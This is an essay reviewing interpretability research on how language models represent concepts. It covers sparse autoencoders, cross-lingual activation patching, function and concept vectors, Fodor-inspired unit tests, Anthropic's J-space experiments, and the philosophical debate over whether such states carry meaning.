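Representing a word as a single point is a simplification, because its activation changes with context. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) therefore treats a concept as a cloud of activations. Across the paper's vocabulary, context shifted the activations by different amounts and in different directions, and no single direction dominated.

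### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who look for word pairs or rings have to choose the concepts in advance, whereas sparse autoencoders learn their features from the activations.

The method relies on the idea that a network can hold more features than it has dimensions, as long as few are active at once. For example, three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can represent three features. If only the second feature is active, with strength 2, the activation is (−1, 1.73). Its dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1, and setting the negative values to zero gives the correct strengths of 0, 2 and 0. But if the first two features are both active with strength 1, the same procedure gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both readings are too low.

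A sparse autoencoder does this with thousands of directions. It computes

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the activation, and z is a longer list of numbers with one entry for each learned direction. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to reduce the squared difference between x and its reconstruction x̂. Most of z must also be kept at zero. Many versions add a penalty for this, while *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), a study of a transformer trained on neural recordings, keeps only the k largest entries. Researchers then read the texts that activate a direction most and label it. Often a language model writes the label, and an automatic score measures how well the label predicts where the direction is active.

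*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) made the optimistic case that the directions a sparse autoencoder learns from a model's activations are interpretable. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) poses the most difficulty for this view. A transformer with random weights has learned no concepts, but its activations still depend on the words in its input. A direction learned from those activations can therefore respond to one topic or phrase and be given a sensible label. Probes have the same problem, since a good score may reflect only what is easy to read from the text.

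Defenders can accept this result and argue that the scores are at fault. The paper seems to have shifted towards that view, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites it under an earlier title, "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". A readable label, like an accurate probe, does not show that a network uses a direction, and an untrained network has no meaningful behaviour for an intervention to change.

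Some researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would find a canonical set of features, one that is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by moving learned directions from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some could replace directions the smaller one already had. Others improved its reconstructions, which showed that its set of features had been incomplete. Leask then trained another sparse autoencoder on the larger one's directions and found that many of them broke down into combinations of simpler ones. A larger autoencoder therefore finds a more complete set of features, but many of those features can still be divided.

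Suppose a small autoencoder has a direction for angry text, and a larger one has separate directions for angry film reviews and angry letters. If both sets of directions predict the network's behaviour equally well, there is no point in arguing about which contains its real concept. Leask advises choosing the size that suits the task or looking for units in some other way, and still using autoencoders where they help. Interventions could give a reason to prefer one set. For example, if the network has one state for anger, changing the direction for angry reviews should also affect how it writes letters.

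Curved representations also make it harder to decide what counts as a concept, because a sparse autoencoder can only add up fixed directions. When a network represents the days of the week as points on a ring, the autoencoder might describe the ring as several separate features even if the network uses it as one variable.

### Changing the concept but not the language

Whatever the carrier is, a concept should stay the same across the different forms in which one thing can appear. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, write this as

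f(t(x)) = f(x)

where x is an input that expresses the concept, f(x) is the network's representation of it, and t is any change that preserves the concept, such as a translation. A state that never changed would pass this test trivially, so the representation must also differ between concepts.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested invariance across languages by patching Llama 2. Each prompt gave five example translations, then a word to translate. In their illustration, the source prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the target prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the activations at the last token of the source prompt into the target prompt, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts.

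| Layer of the patch | Answer that became most probable |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

In the middle row, the model answers with "lemon" in Italian, which is not the right answer to either prompt. By layer 12 the last token carries the output language but not yet the word's meaning. To change the meaning alone, the researchers patched the position of the word to be translated, and the model answered with "book" in Chinese.

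These results don't rule out that the model stores something like "the German word for book" and has a separate procedure for each pair of languages. Dumas and colleagues reasoned that, in that case, an average over several languages would be a useless mixture. They averaged the activations for the same concept in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and when they patched in the result, the probability of the correct Chinese word went up. Averaging over different prompts in a single pair of languages did not have this effect, so the improvement did not come just from smoothing out noise. Five other models showed the same improvement, and Llama 2 could also write a definition of a concept from the averaged activations.

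This is strong evidence for a shared representation of simple words. The researchers point out that they did not test complex concepts or language-specific ones, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

### Heads that recognise a relation and heads that act on it

An invariant state need not be the one that produces the answer. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, looked for both kinds of state in four language models. They presented each of seven relations, such as word and opposite or cause and effect, in open-ended English, in another language and as multiple-choice questions.

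To find the attention heads that drive the answer, they adapted a method from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). A model should complete "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" with "dirty", but the scrambled prompt "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →" gives it no consistent relation to apply. The 2023 paper inserted a head's average activation from intact prompts into scrambled ones and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The sum of the most effective heads' outputs is a function vector.

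One method for finding heads that encode the relation itself compares each head's outputs across 1,050 prompts. It ranks the heads by how consistently prompts with the same relation produce similar outputs, regardless of format. The sum of the top-ranked heads' outputs is a concept vector.

The top five heads on the two lists did not overlap in any of the four models, and the top 100 had between 6 and 39 heads in common. The lists are still related. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, two random lists of 100 would share about 10, but the real ones shared 28.

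The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed pairs of opposites with French translations and ended with "salty". Without steering, the model assigned a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of the French translation, and 2% to "sweet". The table lists the token whose probability rose most when they added a vector for opposites, and the rise in percentage points.

| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
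|---|---|---|
| open-ended English | "sweet", 56 | "sweet", 49 |
| open-ended French | "su", 31 | "sweet", 54 |
| multiple choice | opening bracket, 53 | "sweet", 35 |

The function vector from French prompts favoured French opposites (for example "su", the start of "sucré"), and the one from multiple-choice prompts favoured the bracket that precedes an answer letter. The concept vector favoured "sweet" every time. But concept vectors had smaller effects overall, and almost none when the prompt did not already contain the relation.

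*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023), a philosophical review, counts part of a model as representing a concept if it is active for instances of the concept and if removing or changing it alters the concept's role in the prediction. These conditions help describe the split, since concept vectors do well on the first across formats and function vectors do well on the second. Whether one calls either of them "the concept of opposites" depends largely on which condition one chooses.

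How the two sets of heads are connected is an empirical question. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may detect the relation and pass it to the function heads, or that they may be a backup that plays no part in ordinary answers. Switching off all the concept heads together should weaken the function vector in the first case, but change little in the second unless the function heads are also off. The existing tests patched one head at a time, which can miss a contribution that several heads duplicate.

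### Stricter tests from philosophy

Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people do not use, such as fine textures that help to classify pictures. He doubts that single units represent the human concepts, because the units often respond only weakly to the concept and do not share its role. Experiments on the sentiment neuron fit this view, since removing it from a classifier's inputs made almost no difference. His objection is weaker against researchers who look for directions across many units, though a direction must also respond strongly to the concept and share its role.

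Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, start from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that thoughts are built from concepts much as sentences are built from words. They turned part of his account into tests that a program can run. Their pictures combine one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two outline styles, and each of the 18 combinations has an invented name such as "dax". They tested five image networks, with linear probes to detect each component concept and a linear method to remove it:

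- grounding: changing the shape in a picture changes the predicted name in the right way;
- reuse: one probe for a component works in every combination that contains it;
- modularity: removing one component leaves the others readable;
- causality: removing a component reduces the naming of pictures that depend on it to chance and leaves other naming unaffected.

The networks did well on the first three tests but not on causality. This failure looks serious because Fodor required concepts to act as causes, but it may reflect the limits of the method, which removed only the single most prominent direction for each component, and only from a network's final activations. Copies of the information along other directions could have kept the naming accurate. Lovering and Pavlick accept that better tools might change the result, and they present passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for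 meeting Fodor's criteria.

The results of their tests also depend on the probes and removal method, so the same network could fail with one tool and pass with another. This would be odd if having a concept were a plain fact about the network, but less so if a failure means only that nobody has yet found a carrier that meets the criteria.

### Concepts a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, proposes a different way of picking out carriers. It looks for states that make a model ready to say a particular word, now or later. The method estimates how a small change in the activation h at one layer affects the last layer's activations at the same or a later position:

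J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

E averages over positions and 1,000 prompts, which removes effects specific to one context. Combining J with the model's last step, which turns activations into scores for tokens, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Activations that are sums of a few of these directions make up what the researchers call the J-space. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

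In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, a country or some other item and then name it. They split vectors for such items into the part inside the J-space and the remainder, then used one part or the other to swap in a new item. The J-space part held 6% to 7% of a vector's variance. With both parts scaled to the same size, the new item was among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials with the J-space part and 5% with the remainder.

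The method selects directions for their effect on words, which gives them some built-in advantage in naming things. Their effect on unspoken steps of reasoning is more surprising. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to represent a spider without naming it. Swapping the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers also made vectors for such intermediate steps without using the J-space, then split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder. Across 90 questions, swapping the J-space part produced the predicted answer 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, or 6% when they held the relevant J-space part fixed.

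If the state is a general-purpose concept, the same swap should work whatever the question. Yetman's requirement that one representation serve several tasks implies the same. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 swaps produced the predicted answer, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

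The most important result for the dispute over carriers comes from an experiment in which researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal state for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When questioned, the model named the passage's language as French, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language, and gave "Bonjour" as its word for hello. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence in the middle. The results were similar across eight passages. If a single state for "Spanish" controlled all of these behaviors, the continuation should have switched to French.

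Part of this has a simpler explanation. The researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens, so the model could have picked up the language again from the passage. A second experiment avoids this problem by intervening at every position. The model counted the characters in a line and answered 46. After a swap that replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, it answered 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke lines when it continued the text, although that also depends on the count. In that task, however, the J-space contained no number words, so the swap had almost nothing to exchange, and its failure is weaker evidence than the absence of those words.

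Together, the experiments make it likely that a large model uses one internal representation of a property to talk and reason about it and another to act on it. If so, researchers could run equally good experiments and reach opposite conclusions about whether the model "has the concept" of Spanish. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explanatory article, reproduces a small example on an open model.

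### A pattern of words or something in the world

Experiments can test some disputes about content, because the competing interpretations predict different results for certain inputs. The shared representation that Dumas and colleagues found might be a concept of lemons, or it might be something closer to the English word "lemon". When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small", they found the English word "big" in the J-space. Swapping it for "long" changed the answer to the Chinese character for "long". A further test could use words that English does not distinguish, such as the French "fleuve", a river that reaches the sea, and "rivière", one that joins another river. If the shared representation is really English, patching it into a prompt in another language that makes this distinction should not preserve the difference between the two words.

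In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues found a case where the content of a model's internal states was narrower than the obvious label, "next". Llama 3.1 can name the day that follows Monday, but the researchers found no state that stayed the same between familiar lists, such as weekdays, and puzzles where the answer was the item after a marker in an arbitrary row. The states for familiar lists reflected the order of those lists. The researchers connect this with the trouble such models have with puzzles about strings of letters.

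A cruder example is the image classifiers Freiesleben mentions, which told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A unit in such a network might respond to every husky in the test set but not to a photograph of a husky on grass, which would show that "husky" was the wrong label. He also describes the philosopher Florian Boge's view that networks develop only "functional concept proxies", which can stand in for a concept in some contexts without capturing its meaning. This view is testable in the same way if it is read as a claim about where a network will fail.

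The dispute stops being testable if the proxy works in every context. Bender and Koller could see a text-trained model handle lemons correctly in every language and every puzzle, and still deny that it means lemons. Their opponents would predict the same outputs and the same results from patching. They would use "concept" for a state that produces these results, while Bender and Koller would also require the state to have the right kind of connection to actual fruit.
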